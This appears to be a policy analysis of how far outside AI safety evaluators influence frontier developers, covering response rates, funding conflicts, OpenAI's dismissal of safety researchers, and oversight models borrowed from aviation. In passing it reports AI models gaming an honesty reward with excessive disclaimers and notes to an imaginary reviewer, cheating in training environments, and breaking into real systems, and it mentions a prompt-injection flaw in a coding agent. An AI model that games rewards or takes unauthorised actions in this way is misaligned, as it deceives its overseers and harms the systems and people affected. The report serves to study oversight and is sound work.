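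There is a little evidence from AI vendors more generally that companies act on flaws their policies don't mention. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined vendors' rules for reporting security flaws and found 115 vendors that hadn't updated their policies to address AI vulnerabilities. One was the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had nonetheless patched such flaws, including one that let attackers run their own code by slipping instructions to Cursor's AI agent. Outsiders could see these patches, so they are only weak evidence that companies make fixes nobody outside can see.

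A company's public documents may not show how it handles AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of these risks. They warn that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it for show and do nothing. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange. Even so, companies seem to write least about the kind of risk that many frontier evaluations look for, and it is hard to tell from their silence whether they are managing it.

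One way to estimate *s* is to ask the companies, but those with good answers are presumably more likely to reply, so a survey would tend to overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues also emailed companies, inviting them to correct errors or add missing documents. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. The company survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes six questions about outside testing before release.

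The true rate is almost certainly above 14%, because companies fix some faults without announcing it. It is probably also well below 100%. Crediting an outside evaluator takes little effort and makes a company look responsible, so a developer that had fixed nearly everything would have good reason to say so more often.

### Findings that nobody published

The formula covers only findings that reached the public. Many evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements before they test an unreleased model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that GPT-5's evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned before release. There were hardly any rules in the earliest part of the study's period. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all under non-disclosure agreements, and that nobody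 formally expected it to inform decisions about release.

If a company fixes a fault before launch and the evaluator never publishes it, the study misses a success. But an agreement can equally hide a warning that the company ignored. Suppose evaluators had kept another 60 serious findings private. If companies had fixed 50 of them, the overall rate would rise from 14% to 31%:

(25 + 50) ÷ (179 + 60) ≈ 0.31

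If they had fixed only five, the rate would fall to 13%. Companies largely control what outsiders can publish, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, so the published findings may well not be typical.

### Credit for changes that would have happened anyway

A company's public acknowledgement of an evaluator's finding doesn't prove that the finding caused the change. The company's own staff may have already discovered the same fault and started work on it. In that case, the company might thank the evaluator out of courtesy or for publicity, but it would have changed the model without the evaluation.

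| | The company credits the finding | The company doesn't credit it |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding caused the change** | The study counts it correctly | The study misses it |
| **The change would have happened anyway** | The study counts it by mistake | The study correctly leaves it out |

If companies would have made a share *c* of the 25 credited changes anyway, the share of findings that caused a change becomes:

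0.14 × (1 − *c*) + 0.86*s*

If *c* is 40% and companies make no silent fixes, the result is about 8%. Correcting for mistaken credit can lower the study's 14% figure by at most 14 percentage points, while correcting for silent fixes can raise it by up to 86. The figure is therefore more likely to understate evaluators' influence than to exaggerate it, unless companies make very few silent fixes and often credit evaluators mistakenly.

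It isn't always clear what "caused" should mean, either. An evaluation may only speed up a fix that the company would have made anyway. If the company fixes a flaw in one month rather than six, the evaluator has spared users five months of risk, even though the model ends up the same. Two evaluators may also report the same flaw in the same week. If either report alone would have led the company to fix it, neither was necessary, but that doesn't mean neither had any influence. It is therefore often more sensible to ask how much sooner a fix came than whether a particular report caused it.

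### Better ways to measure influence

#### Retesting with a comparison group

The most direct check is to rerun an old test on a newer model and see whether the fault is gone. Evaluators have plenty of old tests to rerun. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, draws on two years of tests of frontier models. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 allowed evaluators to publish without its approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model, so retests of public models can avoid the agreements that keep so much of the earlier work private.

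A retest can show that a fault has gone, but not that reporting it led to the fix. Newer models often improve for other reasons, so researchers also need to know how often unreported faults disappear. They could find out by searching an old model for faults that nobody had reported before its successor came out, then testing the successor for the same faults.

If 70 of 100 reported faults disappeared from a new model, along with 55 of 100 unreported ones, reporting would account for about 15 of the 70. This estimate holds only if the two groups are similar. People tend to report the most obvious and serious faults, which the company's own staff are also most likely to find, so researchers would have to match the groups for severity. They would also need enough test runs to distinguish a real change from chance, since a fault that appears in 5 of 50 runs before a fix and 3 of 50 afterwards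 may not have changed. A model that has learned to recognise the old test could also pass it without being any safer.

Saeri and colleagues cite a similar comparison from climate policy. When Britain made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to comparable European firms. Comparing them with European firms helps separate the rule's effect from changes happening across Europe at the time. AI researchers could try the same when one state requires a response to findings and others don't, but there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

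#### Reading the private record

Internal messages could show whether a company already knew about a fault, who decided to fix it and why. Embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to see these messages, but their agreement would have to cover past findings, and the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation didn't.

Evaluators could estimate the true response rate by tracing a random sample of the 154 unanswered findings. Suppose they picked 30 and learned that companies had privately fixed 15 because of the reports. The best estimate would then be 57%, with a margin of error from roughly 43% to 71%, much narrower than the present range of 14% to 100%. This might take a small team a few weeks at each company. The companies would have to agree to a random choice, because if they picked the 30 themselves, they could pick the ones they had fixed.

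#### Keeping dated records

Software security has much better data because people routinely record when they report a flaw and when the owner fixes it. According to *SoK*, Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported between 2020 and 2023, and 44 days in 2025. The survey also found that outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5–26% of the reports sent to them in bulk. That range isn't really comparable with the Belfer Center's 14%, which falls within it, because a software fix counts whether or not the maintainer thanks anyone. An AI fault can also be harder to define than a software bug, because a model may misbehave in one run and not the next.

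*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. When a company fails part of an audit, the required remedy would have a deadline and apply to a named part of the company, and the auditors would write a follow-up report on it. Anyone with access to those reports could count the late remedies without interpreting a system card.

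Dates alone would still not show whether a finding led to a fix, because the fix may already have been under way. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving a neutral party a list of its known faults and planned fixes before it reads an evaluator's report. If a fault was already on the list, the evaluator could claim credit only for speeding up the fix.

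## Can researchers stay independent of the companies they try to influence?

Measuring evaluators' influence better would require the companies' cooperation, as does much of the evaluators' ordinary work. A researcher who cooperates with a developer gets access to its models and the attention of people who can fix faults. The developer can then influence the researcher by withdrawing access, paying for the work, offering the researcher a job or editing the report.

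Letting a company choose its evaluators can distort the evidence even if everyone is honest. Suppose two evaluators are equally skilled, but one tends to read ambiguous evidence in the company's favour and the other against it. If the company chooses whom to invite back, the first will get more work. Published evaluations will then become milder, even though neither evaluator has changed how they judge the evidence.

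Companies do refuse access, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did to UK AISI in September 2026. No published evidence shows that the institute's critical findings led to the refusals, but other evaluators may still wonder whether they did. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood Research any information they requested for their Hugging Face investigation.

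### Who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 for outsiders, or just over two per system card on average. The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

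The evaluators' funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. It is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, but this is to be expected, since funders specialise and few have ever taken an interest in AI safety. The mapping also covers only disclosed funding, and the rest could be more or less concentrated. Still, an evaluator with only two or three possible funders has good reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

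Direct payment seems to put fairly little pressure on at least two of the four organisations in OpenAI's November agreements. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to Curi. However, it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. An evaluator that couldn't afford the same analysis without free credits still depends on the company, even though credits aren't income.

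Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI looks more commercial. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not easy to buy, but OpenAI could make another offer, which gives Goodfire's owners a reason to stay on good terms with it.

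### Shared funders and familiar faces

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still have close ties to the people behind the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation, and found that some people had ties to more than one member. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, had advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at a philanthropy with ties to effective altruism.

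Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell were the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors. He expects evaluators to reply that particular donors have given away their shares or particular employees have sold theirs, but he objects to the structure itself. He also thinks the public's trust matters as well as any actual influence.

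His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they have softened a result. Two recent METR reports suggest that they haven't always. METR published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents in August, and in the autumn it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own danger threshold. But shared backgrounds could also influence which questions evaluators think to ask, and a harsh answer to one question doesn't show that they asked the right ones.

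The political attacks are harder to answer because they suggest opposite biases. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism. Closeness to the companies would presumably make an evaluator too lenient, while ties to a movement worried about human extinction might make it too alarmist. No single result can rebut both charges, because a mild report would look too lenient and a harsh one too alarmist.

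A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer for the investigation, but not for the new assessment of OpenAI that METR has since agreed to do. METR would need to keep that investigator off the new work or disclose the connection.

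METR's conflict policy has a sensible test for such cases. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether publishing those details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react, whereas publishing the details would let outsiders judge for themselves.

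The evaluators' other defence is that the field is small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are good at testing models. This is true, and a rule against hiring them would probably make evaluations worse. But hiring them means some conflicts of interest will remain, however careful the evaluators are.

### Who controls the report

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce let both publish, but on different terms. The table compares the terms Transluce has described with those Apollo announced, which Mowshowitz quotes.

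| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Planned publications | One report on incentives in training, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion | A final report, over which Transluce has editorial control |
| What OpenAI may ask it to remove | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
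| Further restriction | No information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What it may say about the gaps | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | What access it requested and didn't get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The rule on employees' statements matters most when there is no written record. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish that finding. If nobody kept logs, it can publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI confirms it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging account out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo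 can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

Transluce's restriction could keep more from the public. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased internal one, and if Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it couldn't publish the result. Yet the public needs outside accounts of these models most, because nobody outside the company can test them.

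The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This prevents OpenAI's managers from keeping bad news from the people who oversee them. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the agreement doesn't provide for sending the full version to any government.

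Redactions can leave readers with very little evidence, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. It is clearly better for the evaluator to control the conclusions than for the company to edit them. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so its financial and personal ties matter much more.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its employees, who know where the problems are. In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

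Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI, so evaluators lose people to the companies too.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it described a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

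OpenAI told NPR that each of the fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not disclosed what information was involved. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

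#### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denying that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

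Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but that he never shared its intellectual property. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, and reported it within minutes. All three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

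#### What outsiders can conclude

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have shared something that OpenAI considered confidential while sincerely believing that the investigation required it, especially if the rules were still changing. OpenAI could settle some of this by naming the policies and the information, though that might expose the information again. METR declined to comment on the firings. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an evaluator.

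Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job has good reason to answer an evaluator's next question briefly, or to check with a lawyer first. The researchers say some of their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The researchers have a grievance, but their claim is plausible.

OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside assessors. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations in the November agreements. They also feared that assessors would get much more limited access. NPR found the November programme much more restrictive than Sam Altman's promise, but no evidence links the restrictions to the firings.

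### Remedies and the pressures they remove

#### Minimum conditions

The most detailed list of remedies, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared shortly before the firings. The open letter of 18 September, with more than 100 signatories, asks all frontier developers to accept five conditions: evaluators are independent and control their own reports; companies host several organisations with different views; evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms; companies don't retaliate against evaluators; and evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies took in more evaluators, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

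The letter says that developers should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It doesn't forbid developers from paying for an evaluation. An evaluator whose fee is fixed in advance could still worry about getting the next contract, so the letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. It doesn't say who should provide that funding.

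Transluce's pilot meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment, controls its report and can speak to the board's committee, but it doesn't have employee-level access. The letter would limit redactions to those that protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, whereas OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information". The letter also has no exception for internal models. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, so he presumably knew he was accepting less when the pilot began. A small organisation can hardly insist on every condition if the alternative is getting no access.

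The letter does less about two of the pressures above. It asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but it leaves the shared philanthropic funders in place, which is much of Bak-Coleman's complaint. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with a company's staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators, not employees like Korbak. Korbak's letter suggests that OpenAI write down how staff may work with outside organisations, which would take little effort and remove some of the fear.

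#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it assesses. OpenAI included such periods, along with conflict disclosures, in its protocols for the November assessments. If an employee of the evaluator can't join OpenAI for a year, they have less reason to impress its managers in the hope of a job offer, though the prospect of a later job could still influence them.

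Longer cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a developer work better, but they make evaluators harder to recruit. The people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them are the people developers most want to hire, and some would avoid evaluation altogether if it closed off their best-paid option for years. Cooling-off periods also don't address conflicts of interest from funding, marriages or friendships.

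#### Saying what the assessment couldn't cover

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and plans to report its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A company can still refuse access or remove evidence, but these rights give it more reason not to, because it can no longer do so quietly.

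In December, Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its project. Without that complaint, readers might have taken the eventual report for a full assessment. But speaking out doesn't restore the missing access, and an evaluator that complains often may not be invited back.

#### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing who chooses and pays the evaluator. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal borrows from existing rules for safety testing and for auditing public companies.

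Pooling the fees would weaken any one company's influence. An evaluator that gets all its income from one developer may have to close if that developer leaves after a harsh report, whereas a pool that ten developers pay into equally would lose 10% if one left. Assigning evaluators neutrally would also address the selection problem described at the start, because lenient evaluators would get no more work than strict ones. Anthropic's June plan included a similar idea for assigning evaluators.

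Two difficulties remain. The fees are optional, so a company that expects bad results can stay out unless a law or its customers pressure it to take part. The clearinghouse would also replace some dependence on companies with dependence on the government. According to the proposal itself, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Given the attacks on METR, a president who disliked a group of evaluators could plausibly try to have the clearinghouse refuse them accreditation.

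The clearinghouse would remove more of the financial pressure than any other remedy here, but a neutrally assigned auditor would still need the company to open its systems and let its employees talk. The forum's conditions on access and publication would probably make more difference than the clearinghouse for OpenAI's November assessments, where at least two evaluators take no money from any developer.

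### How to test a charge of safety-washing

Accusations of safety-washing are easy to make and deny because both sides tend to argue about the company's motives. Effects are easier to test, since an outsider can check whether the company gained credit for an evaluation and whether the evaluation reduced any risk.

Companies gain credit for external testing. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its summer index, partly for the company's "diverse engagement with external testing". A company can get this credit before anyone knows what it did with the results. The credit alone isn't evidence of safety-washing, since a company that takes evaluations seriously deserves it too.

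The useful evidence is how a company responds to an unfavourable finding. If the charge is true, the company will keep advertising the evaluation but make no relevant change, or fix the easy faults and leave the serious ones. It may also drop only the evaluators who criticise it. If the charge is false, at least some findings should lead the company to accept a setback, such as a delayed release, and it should invite critical evaluators back.

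By this test, the charge doesn't hold for David Rein's three weeks at Anthropic, since Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses he found. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice and signed a new agreement with METR after their damaging report. But it also announced employee-level access and then delivered much less, and Apollo says it has narrowed even that. A company that wanted only the publicity might behave this way, but so might one that promised too much in September and then met objections from its own lawyers and security staff.

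The pilots will provide better evidence, and Transluce's should end in January 2027. Critics and supporters could agree now on what would count as evidence. For example, they could check whether OpenAI documents a specific response to each serious finding within 120 days, and whether Transluce's planned second assessment goes ahead even if the first report is harsh. They should also agree to give little weight to a report that finds no problems but has a narrow scope. An evaluator who could examine only a small part of the company may find nothing to fix, which would leave OpenAI's response to bad news untested.

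## Why do findings go unanswered, and what would oblige companies to answer them?

Developers have not publicly documented a specific response to 86% of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study, and none of the laws described above requires a company to answer an outside evaluator. Some of this silence may be deliberate, but much of it probably has more ordinary causes, such as a launch date, a vague promise or a report that nobody was assigned to answer. These causes call for different remedies.

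### Why delay is expensive

A company that delays a model to fix a fault is set back immediately, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. If a model would lead the market for 90 days before a competitor overtook it, a two-week delay would use up about 16% of that lead. Safeguards also cost money after the delay is over. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), tighter security this summer brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

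Companies may delay less than would be good for their own business. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Anthropic gives safety less priority than its business interests over the next 3 to 12 months would justify, and that it is hard for one company to slow down alone even when it would benefit the company. If that is right, better evidence about the risks will help only a limited amount. The remedy for competitive pressure is a rule that also binds competitors, so that a company that stops to fix a fault doesn't fall behind one that carries on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace development.

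The later a problem is found, the longer fixing it delays a release. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. If an evaluator had found the same habits in the finished model a week before launch, Anthropic would have had to choose between a much longer delay and releasing a model with a known fault.

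The obvious solution is to test earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues, so the tests needn't delay the release. But the company has to give evaluators access months before there is a product.

### Why nobody has to reply

Google DeepMind's safety framework, like Anthropic's, promises outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets a company skip them. A less discussed weakness is that the promise covers only whether an evaluation takes place, so a company can keep it in full and never reply to the evaluator.

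During METR's first visit to Anthropic, the company fixed one bug within a day, but METR's public account describes no procedure for what would have happened if the company had declined. Relying on goodwill works well for easy fixes that everyone agrees on, but it gives an evaluator no recourse if a company declines to act on a finding that would postpone a launch.

Making somebody responsible helps only if that person has time to do the job. Anthropic learned this from its own internal warnings. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards for success. Automated monitors flag environments where the model can cheat, and a person decides what to do about each one. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms,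 and the flawed environments stayed in training. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a warning. An outside evaluator's report could easily be wrongly dismissed too, so a company needs a rule for rejecting findings as well as a person to receive them.

### How much can evaluators measure?

Companies can also reply, sometimes fairly, that nobody knows what a result means. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes benchmarks on which models soon reach the top score, results reported without their uncertainty, and certificates that go out of date because the system keeps changing. It adds that the industry has no standards for turning an assessment's findings into practical changes. Anthropic has called detecting its models' worst behaviour before release "unsettled science".

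In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that people are talking about verifying companies' promises before the science is ready for it. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong, and companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too general for that. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, either. Scores on alignment tests don't settle these questions, because training may have taught the model only to do well on the tests.

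Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, would rather see evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors, who can't easily discuss safeguards in private for legal reasons, could then copy the ones that work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from a lenient one.

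Unsettled science is a strong reason not to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to leave a finding unanswered, because many findings don't depend on the unsettled questions. If an evaluator escapes from a test environment, or gets a model to write working malware, the company can reproduce the result and say what it will do. The uncertainty matters more for findings such as signs that a model is hiding its aims. A company might reasonably answer those by saying it needs another experiment, as long as it says which one and when it will finish.

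### Reports compared with incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training, and both cited real break-ins as part of the reason. Because the break-ins were only part of the reason, these cases don't show that companies act only after incidents.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

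OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the incident is a documented cause of some of the changes, since OpenAI says that immediately afterwards it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause is harder to attribute, because it may have resulted partly from a test result and a rule that OpenAI had written in advance, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

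Anthropic followed with a post on 31 August. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it had searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real systems. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal tests, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. In the post, Anthropic described these steps as a response to both those incidents and the one UK AISI had reported. Its September assessment linked the steps to UK AISI's finding less clearly.

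Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year, without any public incident. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the staff moves alongside the August pauses, but Anthropic says the effort behind the moves began in early April. Findings from its own staff were enough to prompt these steps, presumably because those staff worked alongside the people who could act on the findings.

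Neither company's account mentions an outside evaluator's report leading to a pause without an incident. Incidents are harder to ignore because they have a victim, attract press attention, and can't be dismissed as behaviour that happens only in a simulation. But this comparison somewhat overstates their effect, because people notice only the serious incidents, while evaluators report many smaller faults that wouldn't justify a pause. Evaluators also helped uncover some of the incidents. UK AISI discovered the Mythos 5 attack in its own tests, and METR and Redwood Research worked out what had happened at Hugging Face.

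Waiting for incidents is a bad policy even if they push companies to act, because the harm comes before the response and may be far worse next time. Companies also tend to fix whatever has just failed. Anthropic admits that its big security effort in the spring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, which is where the summer's incidents happened. Both companies kept developing new models throughout.

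### Who should have to prove what?

Some campaigners think evaluators are making the problem worse. They argue that when leading scientists warn of human extinction and can't agree on how likely it is, a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. Evaluation reverses this burden of proof, because the company may continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Even then, nothing obliges the company to stop. On this view, evaluators give companies free testing and good publicity while drawing money and skilled people away from the campaign for binding rules. UK AISI says that its tests can't show a system to be safe, so a report that finds no danger doesn't provide the proof these campaigners want.

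Defenders of evaluation reply that the public already bears the burden of proof, since in most countries people may sell a product until a law stops them. Evaluators didn't create that rule, and their evidence can help change it. Legislators can also regulate more easily when somebody already knows how to do the testing. In Illinois, for example, they kept their audit clause after establishing that auditors existed. Drug regulation followed a similar path. In 1938 American law first required companies to show that new medicines were safe, and in 1962 that they worked, each time after a drug had killed or injured many people.

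The objection is right about voluntary testing, and the other side doesn't really dispute that. The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. If companies had to prove today that a much more capable model couldn't escape human control, nobody would know how, so the requirement would amount to a ban, which many of the campaigners would welcome. Anyone who wants development to continue under stricter conditions needs an agreed standard of proof, and Cotra's argument suggests that none exists yet.

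A middle position would require the evaluator to show a credible hazard, and the company then to show that it had dealt with the hazard. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the research itself is too dangerous, but companies could no longer leave a fault unanswered once an evaluator had proved it.

### How air-safety investigators get replies

The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies' responses more consistent.

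Inspectors in those industries get their influence in different ways. Slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors, so the inspectors hardly need a separate right to a reply. The national bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Aviation is the most useful comparison for AI because its accident investigators usually get an answer even though they can't order anyone to fix anything.

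Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, many of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft.

Federal law then requires the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The reply is public, and the NTSB judges whether it is acceptable and tracks what happens next. The department also reports to Congress every year on the recommendations still outstanding.

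In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA published its answers to the resulting recommendations on the last day of the 90-day window. The head of the FAA was due to testify about them before a Senate subcommittee the next day.

Some of the answers promised less than a fix. Investigators had found that the airport's official grade, which determines controllers' pay, had made it harder to keep enough staff in the tower. The FAA replied that it would study the grade again the following year. Still, everyone could see what the FAA had and hadn't agreed to, and senators could ask about it in public.

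Even after a reply, changes can take years. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* says that most cockpit voice recorders kept only the last two hours of sound, so aircraft often recorded over the part investigators needed. The FAA had a duty to reply to the NTSB's recommendation to keep 25 hours, which made the delay visible, but it adopted the recommendation only after the problem had been known for years.

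AI evaluators lack two things that make the NTSB's system work. The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission, but evaluators need a developer's permission to see almost anything that isn't public. The NTSB can also address its recommendations to a regulator, which can then impose the same fix on every airline, so no airline loses business by acting first. The US has no equivalent of the FAA for AI evaluators to address, though in Europe the AI Office could in principle serve as one.

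### GovAI's route for AI findings

GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments includes many of the same measures, but companies could adopt most of them without a law. The evaluator would send its findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person would be formally accountable for reviewing them and overseeing the company's response.

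The company would then publish a follow-up report listing the recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and dates, and giving reasons for any it declines. It would later provide progress updates. The evaluator would publish its own report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company hasn't yet dealt with. Readers could then compare the two public lists, which would be much easier than checking a sentence in a system card.

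Serious or unresolved findings could go higher, and each further step fixes a weakness in the one before.

| Who receives the finding | What this adds | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior employee | Somebody has the job of answering | That person may play down bad news or lack the authority to delay a launch |
| The board or another oversight body | People who can overrule managers | The body may not be independent, and the parties may disagree about what counts as serious |
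| A government body | Powers to investigate or order a fix | Companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them |

GovAI recommends the first two steps now. It would add the government route later, as embedded assessments mature, but warns that this may be difficult while assessments remain voluntary. It also wants individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection in case the agreed route fails. Once evaluators leave, they can't tell whether the company did what it promised. Permanent teams, which GovAI prefers, would solve that but require considerable staff.

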